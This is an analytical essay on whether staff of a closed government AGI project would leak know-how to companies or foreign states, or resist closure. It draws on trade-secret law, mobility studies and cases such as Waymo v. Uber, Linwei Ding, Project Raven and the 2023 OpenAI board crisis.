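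Congress has passed no such rule for AI. If a company independently discovers a method that the project has classified, it can generally use that method. But a former project researcher who worked there could not tell her colleagues that the method was sound, or warn them that the project had tried it and given up.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret, even if no public money paid for it. Roughly 6,000 such orders have been in force in recent years. But the Act mainly affects inventors who apply for patents, and AI companies keep many of their methods secret instead of patenting them.

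Export rules can apply even when nobody leaves the country. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague, the law generally treats this as an export to the colleague's home country, unless the colleague is a permanent resident or has a similar protected status. By one measure, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, according to AI Frontiers, so a former project engineer could break the rules in an ordinary team meeting. But the rules mostly exclude published research, and their coverage of AI is patchy. A January 2025 regulation would have controlled the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, but the Commerce Department announced in May that it was withdrawing the regulation.

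Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The law would probably matter most for methods that a company had shared with the project or developed for it as a contractor, since the company could sue to protect them.

California makes it hard for an employer to act before a secret has leaked. The state voids non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a competitor for a set period, and in 2024 it extended the ban to agreements signed elsewhere, as Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains. Its courts also reject the argument, accepted in some other states, that an employee whose new job is similar enough to the old one will inevitably disclose secrets. A former employer in California has to show that someone improperly acquired, disclosed or used a secret, according to the lawyer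 Sarah Tishler in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Under these rules a researcher could leave the project and join a direct competitor immediately, though Congress could write different rules for project staff.

### How much knowledge moves when people do?

*Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility* (Stoyanov and Zubanov, 2012) used Danish records that match manufacturing workers to their employers to measure what firms gain by hiring from more productive ones. Firms that did so became more productive a year later, by an amount equal to 0.35 per cent a year for the average firm. The gain was larger when the recruits were better educated or more skilled. The records don't show what recruits told their new colleagues, so some of the gain may reflect the quality of the recruits rather than knowledge from their old firms.

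Michigan had long refused to enforce non-compete clauses, but in 1985 its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, while reforming its competition law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to compare job changes among inventors in Michigan and in states that still did not enforce the clauses. After the repeal, Michigan inventors became about 8 per cent less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in the other states. The fall was larger among those with narrow technical specialities, who had fewer employers to choose from outside their old company's field. Frontier AI researchers would probably resemble these specialists.

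The same pattern appears in California, but the evidence is less conclusive. In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer used monthly survey data to follow college-educated men in the computer industry. Those in Silicon Valley changed employers about 40 per cent more often than the sample average. Computer workers elsewhere in California also moved often, which is what one would expect if state law were responsible, but California differs from other states in many ways.

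In *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) examined changes in state law between 1991 and 2014. When a state made noncompete agreements easier to enforce, patenting fell by 16 to 19 per cent over the next ten years. Free movement between companies seems to help an industry invent more, which is a benefit unless the government closed its project to slow the industry down.

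Lawsuits also seem to limit this loss of knowledge somewhat. Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis (2009), in *Reputations for Toughness in Patent Enforcement*, found that American semiconductor firms with a history of suing lost less knowledge to competitors when their inventors left. They measured this by how often the new employers' patents cited the old firm's. Several of these studies rely on patents, which are public, so they reveal little about secrets. But they suggest that a good deal of useful knowledge moves with people through ordinary job changes, and that the law can slow it.

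### What happened between Waymo and Uber?

The best-documented case of an engineer taking secrets to a competitor comes from the self-driving car industry. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff's Motion* (2017), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out facts that Judge William Alsup thought a trial would probably confirm. In December 2015, Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on the Google project that became Waymo, downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files. He connected a portable storage device to his work laptop for about eight hours and wiped the laptop four days later. He resigned in January 2016, and in August Uber bought his new company for about $680 million and put him in charge of its self-driving programme.

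The files came to 9.7 gigabytes, so even a limit of 10 gigabytes a day would not have stopped him. Google's systems had recorded the download, but its investigators didn't find it until about October 2016, after several other employees had left to join him. Waymo got evidence that Uber might be using the designs in December, when a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee into an e-mail with drawings of an Uber circuit board.

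Alsup found that Uber knew, or should have known, that Levandowski had the files. It was less clear whether Uber had used them. Searches of Uber's servers had not found them, and Levandowski refused to answer most questions, citing his right not to incriminate himself. Two features of Uber's laser sensor matched Waymo's closely enough to raise serious questions. But Alsup thought Waymo had claimed far too much in its list of 121 secrets, and dismissed one item as "Optics 101". He wrote that general engineering principles are part of what technical employees know, and that no company can own them.

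The judge barred Levandowski from working on the sensors but let Uber continue developing them. He feared that misuse "might be virtually untraceable", because an engineer could consult stolen files at home and Uber could attribute any breakthrough to his brilliance. If misuse is that hard to trace when someone has taken 14,000 files, it would be even harder to trace when someone relies only on memory.

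Waymo and Uber settled in February 2018, before a jury could decide whether Uber had used Waymo's secrets. Waymo's parent company received Uber shares worth $245 million. Uber and Levandowski maintained throughout that the secrets never reached Uber's servers or its development work, according to Gizmodo. Prosecutors later charged Levandowski with 33 counts of trade-secret theft, and he pleaded guilty to one. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California reports in *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* that he admitted downloading an internal progress report with the intent to benefit himself and Uber. Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he served any of the sentence.

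If F in the model is set to the fine and restitution, the threshold for a researcher on $1 million rises from about $111,000 to about $206,000, at a one-in-ten chance of detection. Eighteen months in prison would raise it much further for most people. But Waymo said that Google had paid Levandowski more than $120 million, so his case is a reason not to rely on high pay to keep people honest.

### What have the AI companies alleged?

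Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, after eight of its employees left for OpenAI in quick succession. It alleged that two engineers, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code with them. In a separate suit against Li, xAI obtained a temporary order that kept him out of OpenAI until xAI could confirm that he had deleted its information, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. Beck Reed Riden points out that this early success weakened the larger case, because OpenAI could hardly have used Li's knowledge at work if he never started there.

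Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the case against OpenAI in February 2026. According to Daily Journal, she wrote that the two men had moved source code to their personal devices but that nothing indicated OpenAI had encouraged it. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so she did not find that either man had stolen anything.

The amended case depended on a presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to xAI, his slides described its training recipes, which ones had worked best, and the problems it had run into. If so, the slides combined written designs, ideas and knowledge of failures, all of which a former project researcher might discuss in a job interview.

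Lin dismissed the amended case in June. In her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, she reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that asking does not amount to inducing them to reveal secrets. The first slide was marked "confidential", but she thought OpenAI's engineers might have assumed this referred to Li's promise to keep the recruitment private. Even if they had recognised a trade secret, passively receiving it would not have made OpenAI liable. She did not decide whether Li had revealed any secrets. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that xAI has appealed.

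The ruling reasonably protects ordinary hiring, but it would do little to help a government contain what its former staff know. A company could learn something important from a candidate who said too much, without being liable to her previous employer. Classification law would still apply to the candidate, but it could be enforced only if someone found out what she had said.

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, alleges much more deliberate conduct. Apple claims that a former engineer kept a company laptop and used it to download dozens of files after joining OpenAI, and that an OpenAI executive asked candidates to bring Apple parts to interviews. These allegations are untested. According to Mondaq, OpenAI's strongest defense may come from a 2020 case that Apple won, where a California court held that former employees may use their own knowledge in a new job.

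Proving that a company used a stolen AI method would be harder still. In an earlier dispute between two self-driving car companies, the court accepted as evidence an expert's testimony that the defendant could not have developed its abilities independently in the ten weeks after a key employee left the plaintiff. But AI companies announce new abilities all the time, and Beck Reed Riden argues that outsiders would struggle to tell a stolen improvement from one developed independently. Even the developers can't fully explain how their models produce a given result.

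### When would spreading the know-how do harm?

Some people would reply that this matters little if the know-how stays with American companies. The project would probably have recruited from those companies, so they might already know most of its methods. Where they didn't, the public might benefit from former staff bringing better ways of testing models or protecting weights, and taxpayers would get something back from an expensive programme. This reply is convincing if the government closed the project to save money or because it decided that companies could do the work better.

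The effect would still depend on how the staff were spread among companies. If they scattered among several, each company would gain a little, but one that hired the whole core team could acquire the project's lead in a few months. A foreign spy service might also find that company easier to penetrate than the project had been.

The reply is much weaker if the government closed its project to slow AI down. Suppose the project was a year ahead of the companies. Closing it would delay the frontier by about a year, while the companies caught up. If former staff helped them catch up in six months, half the benefit would be lost. Even a nationwide halt might not gain much time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

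Former staff could also weaken a limit on computing power by sharing more efficient training methods. Halving the computation needed to train a model has the same effect as doubling the limit for everyone who knows the method.

The harm would also depend on how quickly the know-how went out of date. If companies continue to cut the computation they need by a factor of three each year, they will take about seven and a half months to match a secret method that halves it. A researcher who waited that long before joining a company would bring a much less valuable secret. Under a halt that stopped companies from improving their own methods, the secret could remain valuable for years.

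## Would well-paid experts still work for foreign programmes?

A foreign laboratory could learn a lot by hiring a former employee of the project, or by paying her for advice while she worked for an American company. The hopeful argument is that she would refuse because she had a good job at home. The Soviet surveys can't test this, because nearly all the respondents were poor. A better test is to look at people who worked for foreign buyers even though they had good jobs or could easily have found them.

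### American hackers in the Emirates

In 2014 Lori Stroud, who had worked at the US National Security Agency (NSA), took a job in Abu Dhabi with Project Raven, a unit that hacked phones and computers for the government of the United Arab Emirates. Reuters reported in January 2019 that more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives worked there. Recruits could earn over $200,000 a year and some managers over $400,000. Stroud also had a reason to want a fresh start, because she had recommended Edward Snowden for a post on her NSA team shortly before he leaked the agency's secrets, and she felt her reputation never recovered.

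An American contractor ran the project until the start of 2016, when an Emirati company, DarkMatter, took it over. Three of the Americans, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, joined DarkMatter as senior managers after it offered them higher pay and a bigger budget, according to the Justice Department. Their team then used tools that could break into a phone without its owner clicking on anything. The three men had no licence to provide such services to a foreign government, although they had been told more than once that they needed one.

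The FBI questioned some of the staff when they came home. Stroud, who discovered that the project was spying on Americans, later described it to reporters. In September 2021 the three managers agreed to pay $1.685 million between them and to give up any future US security clearance. In return, prosecutors promised to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to the terms.

Experienced hackers with security clearances could easily find work in the United States, so none of these people had to go abroad. But the Emirates was an American ally, and some recruits believed that Washington had approved the work. Joining probably felt more like changing contractors than defecting. Much of what they supplied was skill learned while working for their own government, which they could take to Abu Dhabi without copying any files.

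### An executive sells from his desk

Peter Williams, an Australian, ran Trenchant, a unit of the American defence company L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the United States and its close allies. While still in that job, he stole at least eight components of these tools over three years and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government, according to the US Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty to Selling Stolen Trade Secrets to Russian Broker*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* reports that he also took payment for technical support after the sales.

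Trenchant eventually noticed a leak, and Williams reportedly blamed one of his own developers and fired him (SecurityWeek repeats this claim). Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and other property. The US Treasury sanctioned the broker, Operation Zero, which it said had passed the tools to at least one unauthorised user (The Hacker News, 2026).

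Zetter reports in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* that the executive's side blamed depression and money troubles. His lawyer said he had picked the tools he thought "least likely to create harm". A well-paid person can still be short of money, and someone who wants to sell a secret can usually persuade himself that it is fairly harmless.

His case also shows that a foreign government need not outbid rich American companies unless it wants the expert to emigrate. Williams kept his salary while he sold the tools, so the Russian payments only had to be large enough to make the risk seem worthwhile. He admitted costing his employer $35 million. If the $1.3 million is roughly what he received, he made about 4 per cent of that loss. The share may have been higher, since CyberScoop says he sold the tools for "millions of dollars".

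His good job also gave him the access he needed to steal. Someone who has left a closed state project no longer has access to its files, but if she joins an American AI company, she gets access to that company's files.

### A Google engineer starts a company in China

Linwei Ding became a Google software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems that join thousands of AI chips into a single computer. According to The Wire China, which followed his trial, a recruiter in China put him in touch with six companies, with little result, and then with a start-up called Rongshu. In June 2022 Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month, about $168,000 a year. Google usually pays engineers at his level more than that once stock is included. The attraction was probably the title, and later the chance to own a company.

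Ding began copying Google documents in May 2022, the month of his first call with Rongshu's chairman. By December 2023 he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages to a personal account. The government said about 2,400 of them contained trade secrets about Google's own AI chips and the software that coordinates them. Prosecutors had no evidence that he sent the documents to anyone. When the chairman asked him to tell Rongshu's staff about Google's internal library, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that a person's knowledge was no longer confidential after they left the job. Many departing engineers would probably agree with him, and California law partly supports that view.

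He left Rongshu in 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, while still at Google. He told investors that he could copy and adapt Google's technology to build an AI supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He had an intern swipe his badge at the office to hide a trip to China.

Google nearly failed to catch Ding. In early December 2023 its investigators asked him about 66 uploaded files, accepted his signed statement that he had deleted anything confidential, and closed the inquiry. A few weeks later an outsider told Google that Ding had presented Zhisuan at an event in Beijing, and the investigators then found the rest of the files. Ding had pasted text and screenshots into a notes app, which removed the labels that Google's monitoring software looked for.

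In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that these counts required proof that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The judge thought the evidence of this too weak for the months in which Ding took the files. Ding did meet Chinese state-owned companies and apply to a government talent programme, but only in late 2023. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

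In September the judge sentenced him to about a year in prison, fined him $25,000 and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. A Broadcom engineer who took trade secrets to a Chinese start-up, and referred to them at work there, got a shorter sentence, eight months (US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*).

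The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned both Ding's company, Zhisuan, and MiraclePlus, the Chinese start-up programme that it says funded Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but The Wire China describes an investment agreement that Ding signed with MiraclePlus in November 2023.

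### The engineers behind China's chip machine

The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a working prototype of one with the help of former ASML engineers. Many of the recruits were Chinese-born, and some had recently retired. China had offered such experts signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. Some recruits worked under false names, and one recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases.

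Reuters, which learned of the project from people familiar with it, mentioned no criminal charges against the team. ASML could do little to track former staff, partly because European privacy law limits such tracking. At the time of the report, the machine could generate the light but had not made a working chip. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

Of the four cases, this is the closest to a closed state AGI project. The retirees no longer had access to ASML's files, so much of their value lay in what they remembered and could do. They were not poor and had no job to lose, and they joined a state programme with the money and equipment to use their experience. A dismissed AI researcher with another job would have more to lose, but one who had already made her fortune might not care much about the next salary.

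### Which motives does a good job weaken?

Ding's wish to help China is hard to separate from his wish to get rich. He wrote in his talent-programme application that he wanted to help the country build world-class computing, but applicants generally write what they think the funder wants. There is clearer evidence that Chenguang Gong, an American defence engineer who applied for Chinese talent-programme money, wanted to help China. In a 2019 e-mail quoted by the US Department of Justice, he said that he "took a risk" because he worked for an American military company, and that he hoped to contribute to China's advanced military electronics. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison for stealing trade secrets.

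The table matches the motives to these cases. Several people had more than one motive, and the last column is a judgement.

| Motive | Cases | Effect of a good job at home |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | Project Raven, Williams, the ASML engineers' bonuses | Strong if the person would have to give up the job, weak if she could sell in secret and keep it |
| More interesting work or more authority | Ding, the Project Raven managers' bigger budget | Strong only if the job at home offers something similar |
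| Family and nationality | Probably some of the ASML engineers | Weak |
| Ideology or patriotism | Gong, perhaps Ding | Very weak |
| Grievance | Stroud | Moderate, because a new employer can offer a fresh start |

Interesting work may matter most under an international halt, because American companies could then no longer match foreign offers of frontier research. An applied job would do little to satisfy someone like Ding, who already had a secure job and wanted to build something under his own name.

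When experts have a grievance against their employer, it helps to have other employers in the same country. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who worked on AI at Anthropic, wrote in October 2025 that the company's public hostility to China accounted for about 40 per cent of his decision to leave. He moved to Google DeepMind, another leading Western laboratory. If Anthropic or a state project had been the only Western laboratory, he might have had to choose between tolerating such hostility and leaving the field or the country.

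These cases don't show how often well-paid experts sell secrets abroad. Suppose investigators have uncovered ten who did. There were 20 in total if investigators catch half of them, and 500 if they catch one in 50. Nobody knows which figure is closer, or how many experts turned down an offer. The known cases are also likely to be the careless ones. Google caught Ding after he had promoted himself on stage, and a more discreet engineer who gave private advice might never have been noticed. The cases do show that some people with good jobs sell secrets, but not whether they do so less often than poor people.

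### When a government pushes experts out

In 1950 Qian Xuesen had about as good a job as an American rocket scientist could have. He was a professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The US military had trusted him to question captured German rocket engineers at the end of the Second World War, and in 1949 he had applied for American citizenship. Then the FBI accused him of having been a communist in the 1930s, which he denied, and the government withdrew his security clearance.

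Caltech kept him on, but he could no longer do the secret work that made up much of his field. Within weeks he decided to go back to China. Officials had just judged him too dangerous to employ, but they didn't want him to leave with what he knew. They detained him for two weeks and then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. In 1955 the United States let him go during negotiations over Americans held in China. He soon took charge of China's new missile programme and led its early development.

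It is hard to say how much difference the American decision made. Qian's father was still in China, so he might have returned eventually. The Soviet Union gave China missiles and blueprints in the programme's first years, so China would probably have built its own missiles without him, though perhaps later. But a good salary was not enough to keep an expert whom his adopted country had publicly declared untrustworthy. Chinese engineers still know the story. One of Ding's employees compared their situation to the hardships Qian had endured on his return, and Ding asked him to drop the subject.

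Something similar may be happening to Russian scientists now. T-invariant's *The Passport Black Mark* describes Nikita Asmedianov, a Russian physicist who left Siberia for Israel in September 2022, just after Russia began drafting men for the war in Ukraine. He published 14 papers there during his doctorate but couldn't get a long-term post without citizenship. A French fusion start-up offered him a job, but France refused him a visa as a security risk. The start-up then withdrew the offer and dismissed its Russian staff. He has appealed in a French court and has interviews coming up in China. A Russian colleague who received an identically worded refusal from France has an offer from the United Arab Emirates.

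The article blames wider European export controls from September 2025, and argues that universities and companies find it simpler to exclude all Russians than to decide which ones are safe. It follows one man and includes no count of similar cases, so it can't show how many scientists have gone to China for this reason, and Asmedianov had not gone when it was published. His skills include simulating explosions, which has military uses, so the French officials may have had a reason they didn't share. Still, he had fled Russia and was trying hard to work in the West, and he may end up working in China because the West turned him down.

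After a state AGI project closed, a government might face the same problem with its foreign-born staff. If it restricted the remaining frontier or inspection work to citizens, or pressed companies to do so, private demand would help these researchers very little, because companies could not hire them for the work they did best. Their visas might also run out while they looked for other work. A researcher born in China would have a strong offer from a Chinese laboratory and a weak one from an American software company, and the American government would have caused most of that difference.

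Exclusion isn't always a mistake, since Gong misused the trust of an American defence company. But a ban also covers many people who would never have passed anything on. A government that barred 1,000 foreign-born researchers because it feared that five were leaking secrets would send 100 experienced people to a rival if a tenth of those barred took jobs there. The five could still have done more harm, because someone inside a laboratory can keep sending new secrets, while a departed researcher's knowledge goes out of date. But a government that counted only the leaks it prevented would overlook most of the harm done by the ban.

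The case of Ding, who was convicted of stealing Google's AI secrets, could end similarly. His lawyers told the court that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company and that the United States might deport him. Deportation would send him to the country that prosecutors accused him of trying to help.

### How many AI researchers move?

*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracked where people with American doctorates in science and engineering lived, using the addresses on their later papers. About 10 per cent had left the United States within five years and 25 per cent within 15. In AI, between 20 and 30 per cent had left within 15 years. China has been the most common destination since the mid-2000s.

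Leaving is therefore normal, but moving to China is less common. About half of the 2015–19 graduates who left within five years went to Asia, and about 40 per cent of those who went to East and South Asia chose China. So about a fifth of the leavers, or roughly 2 per cent of all graduates, were probably in China five years after finishing. These figures cover all science and engineering subjects, so the share for AI could be higher. The method also counts only people who kept publishing, so it could miss researchers who joined secretive Chinese companies.

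The researchers who worry governments most seem to have stayed in America, at least until recently. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 of them still there. A few prominent researchers have left for Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and another Yao Shunyu, who had been at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at Tencent later that year. Neither man lacked job offers in America, and neither has been accused of taking secrets.

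Chinese laboratories also depend less on returning staff than they once did. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, many for only a year.

China also tries to keep its own experts at home. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Around the same time, *The Information* reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that China had stopped two founders of Manus, an AI start-up, from leaving the country while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

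These limits give an American researcher with a Chinese offer a reason to hesitate. If she later wanted to come home, Chinese officials might object to her leaving, and American officials might be suspicious of her when she arrived. That risk should deter people who care mainly about pay or interesting work, since they could probably find both without giving up their freedom to travel. It would matter less to someone who wanted to live in China anyway.

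### Which foreign employers could use what they know?

A nuclear weapons designer could be useful even to a fairly poor country such as North Korea. Frontier AI know-how is harder to use without a great deal of compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that train and run models. A good team gets roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second from one Nvidia H100 chip. At that rate, a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, about a hundred times what OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B needed, would take about 145 days on 100,000 chips and nearly 40 years on 1,000.

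Very few foreign employers have close to 100,000 such chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15 per cent. Most other governments could pay a famous researcher but would struggle to give her enough machines to use what she knew. The lack of machines would also put off anyone who cared about the work.

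Ding's search for a job suggests that know-how can be hard to transfer even to a country with chips. One Chinese company told his recruiter that Google's employees might not adapt well elsewhere because its in-house systems were so highly developed. An investor turned down his project with Rongshu because the plan left out too many technical details. At his trial, a defence expert said it was very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it, from the documents he took. The expert was paid to help Ding, but the Chinese employers and investors had no reason to. ASML's former engineers have run into a similar limit, since the optics in their prototype are reportedly not as good as those ASML buys from the German company Zeiss.

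This protection is weakest against the employers that matter most. China's leading laboratories have enough chips to train models close to the frontier, but American export controls have made those chips scarce, so a method that halved the computation they needed would be worth more to them than to an American competitor with chips to spare. They could also afford to hire a whole team, which would preserve more of what its members knew. The United Arab Emirates, which once recruited American hackers for Project Raven, is now building one of the world's largest AI data-centre complexes with American companies. A researcher who went there might feel, as some of the hackers did, that she was working for a country friendly to the United States.

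Some knowledge from an AGI project would be useful without many chips. Someone who knew how the project guarded its weights could help a spy service steal an already trained model. A buyer could also use hacking methods that the project's models had discovered, just as Williams's customers could use what he sold them without a data centre.

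## Would staff with other jobs to go to resist restraint?

A researcher who would never sell a secret might still fight to keep the project open. The hopeful argument is that she wouldn't bother, and it runs as follows:

1. People resist the closure of a programme to protect their livelihoods.
2. AI staff could earn as much elsewhere.
3. So AI staff would resist closure less.

Many researchers would have other jobs to go to if companies were still doing frontier work when the project closed, but most would not under an industry-wide halt. People also fight for much besides their own employment. Even if job security were all that mattered to them, staff with good offers might resist less often but win more often, because an employer who needs them has to listen.

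### What a good salary doesn't replace

Suppose a researcher earns $180,000 a year on the project and has turned down $600,000 from a company. Closure would raise her pay by $420,000 a year, but she may not welcome it, because she has already refused that raise to stay. Whatever keeps her there is worth at least $420,000 a year to her, and she may not find it anywhere else. So the easier it is to leave, the more the remaining staff will be people who value the project for something other than pay.

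Some staff with other jobs to go to could still resist closing the project because they believe in its mission. A researcher who thinks only a government can be trusted with AGI would see closure as handing the technology to companies she distrusts. Others would miss the status. The person who runs the country's most important training run may brief the president, but at a company she would be one of several hundred well-paid researchers. Access to compute could matter even more. If the government had taken most of the specialised chips for its project, no company could offer researchers the same experiments, whatever it paid them.

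Of the motives for resisting restraint, fear of a rival state is probably the one that a job offer weakens least. Someone who believes that China will build AGI first if America stops would oppose closure even if it made her rich. But she could fight a budget cut that left China racing and still support a treaty that bound China and let inspectors check compliance, even though the treaty would do far more damage to her career.

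Concern for their livelihood still explains a lot about why the rest of the workforce would resist restraint. A compliance officer or a technician at a remote site has worse job prospects than a senior researcher, and so has reason to write to a congressman simply to protect their job.

### Agencies, contractors and districts can't change jobs

Staff are only some of the people who would want the project to continue. President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, but test flights of the prototypes continued, and President Reagan revived the programme in 1981. The main contractor had suppliers in nearly every state, which gave many members of Congress a reason to support the bomber. Their districts stood to lose work if it was cancelled, even if its engineers could find jobs at other companies.

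Private demand might soften some of this resistance. If AI companies were short of computing power, the firm that built the project's data centre could rent it to them, and the county would keep its jobs and tax revenue. An international halt would remove this option, along with the engineer's option of a private-sector job, because no one would be allowed to use the machines for frontier training.

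The agency in charge has no such alternative. Its senior officials could find other posts, but the agency would lose a budget of perhaps several billion dollars a year and the influence it brings. It would have a reason to defend the project even if every researcher had already accepted a private-sector job, and it could ask Congress for money to hire replacements.

### When a threat to leave works

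In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in an organisation that is going wrong can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Easy exit often weakens voice, since people who can leave have less need to argue. But Hirschman also saw that the possibility of exit can strengthen a complaint, because managers pay more attention to someone they might lose.

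A good outside offer may therefore make a researcher care less about changing the government's mind but better able to change it. Which effect matters more depends on what the government wants from her. If it is closing the project for good, threatening to resign gives her very little leverage, because she is about to be dismissed anyway. The threat is strongest against moderate restraint, such as a six-month pause or a slow safety review before each training run, because the government will still need her afterwards.

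An exception is a government that closed the project to slow AI down. It would care a great deal if the whole team threatened to continue the same work elsewhere. OpenAI's board faced a similar threat in November 2023.

### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI voted 4–0 to fire Sam Altman. The directors relied partly on a report by Ilya Sutskever, a fellow director and the company's chief scientist. In it, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely, according to Piedmont Exedra's (2026) coverage of Sutskever's testimony in a later lawsuit. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his seat on the board and resigned the same day.

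Microsoft had a large investment to protect. Luciano-Adams (2026) recounts in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that by Saturday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to house Altman and his colleagues. Nadella testified that he didn't want them to start a separate company or be recruited by other companies. He offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee who left.

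The staff organised over the weekend. In a letter to the board, they threatened to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and brought Altman back. About 500 people signed at first, and more than 700 had signed by Monday afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of that day, 747 of the 770 staff, or 97 per cent, had signed (The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023)). Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman three days earlier, also signed.

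The board gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Nadella later acknowledged that he had vetoed some proposed replacements and approved others. Sutskever said in court that he had changed his vote because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called it "a Hail Mary".

In their letter, the staff claimed that the board had told executives it would be consistent with OpenAI's mission to let the company be destroyed. If so, a threat of mass resignation should not have frightened the directors much. But Microsoft had offered the staff jobs. If they went there, OpenAI would collapse and they would continue the same research for a profit-making company that no nonprofit board controlled. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us", made the threat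 to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage.

After Altman's dismissal, staff who had been promised equivalent jobs put up one of the fastest and most complete employee revolts on record. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who can easily find other work will accept a decision without resisting. But the staff were defending a leader and a company rather than opposing a pause, and investors also pressed for Altman's return, so the staff were not solely responsible for it.

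A government would have more power than OpenAI's board had, since it could own the chips, classify the work and perhaps forbid a company from hiring the whole team. But if it did none of these things, one large employer could weaken its control of the project by offering to hire the staff, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's.

### Were they protecting their shares?

OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. They had planned to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023), citing The Information, reported that the sale had been close to completion but was in doubt after the firing. According to a report reproduced by The Loadstar, three former employees who had planned to sell now expected either no sale or a lower price.

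The share sale was on again as soon as Altman returned. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. That comes to about $1.3 million for each of the 770 employees, but other shareholders could sell too, so the average per employee was probably lower.

The staff plainly had a financial interest in Altman's return, but that may not be why they signed. Microsoft's plan would have protected at least some of their wealth even if they left, because its new subsidiary was to acquire the equity stakes of those who followed Altman, at an estimated cost of about $25 billion. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* attributes that estimate to one of OpenAI's co-founders, while The American Bazaar attributes it to Microsoft. It is unclear how much ordinary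 employees knew about the plan when they signed. If they expected Microsoft to compensate them for their shares, they could threaten to leave without expecting to lose much money.

Other motives would also explain the signatures. Some employees admired Altman, some thought the board had behaved badly, and hardly anyone wants to be among the 3 per cent who stay when everyone else leaves. Toner later said that many had feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman.

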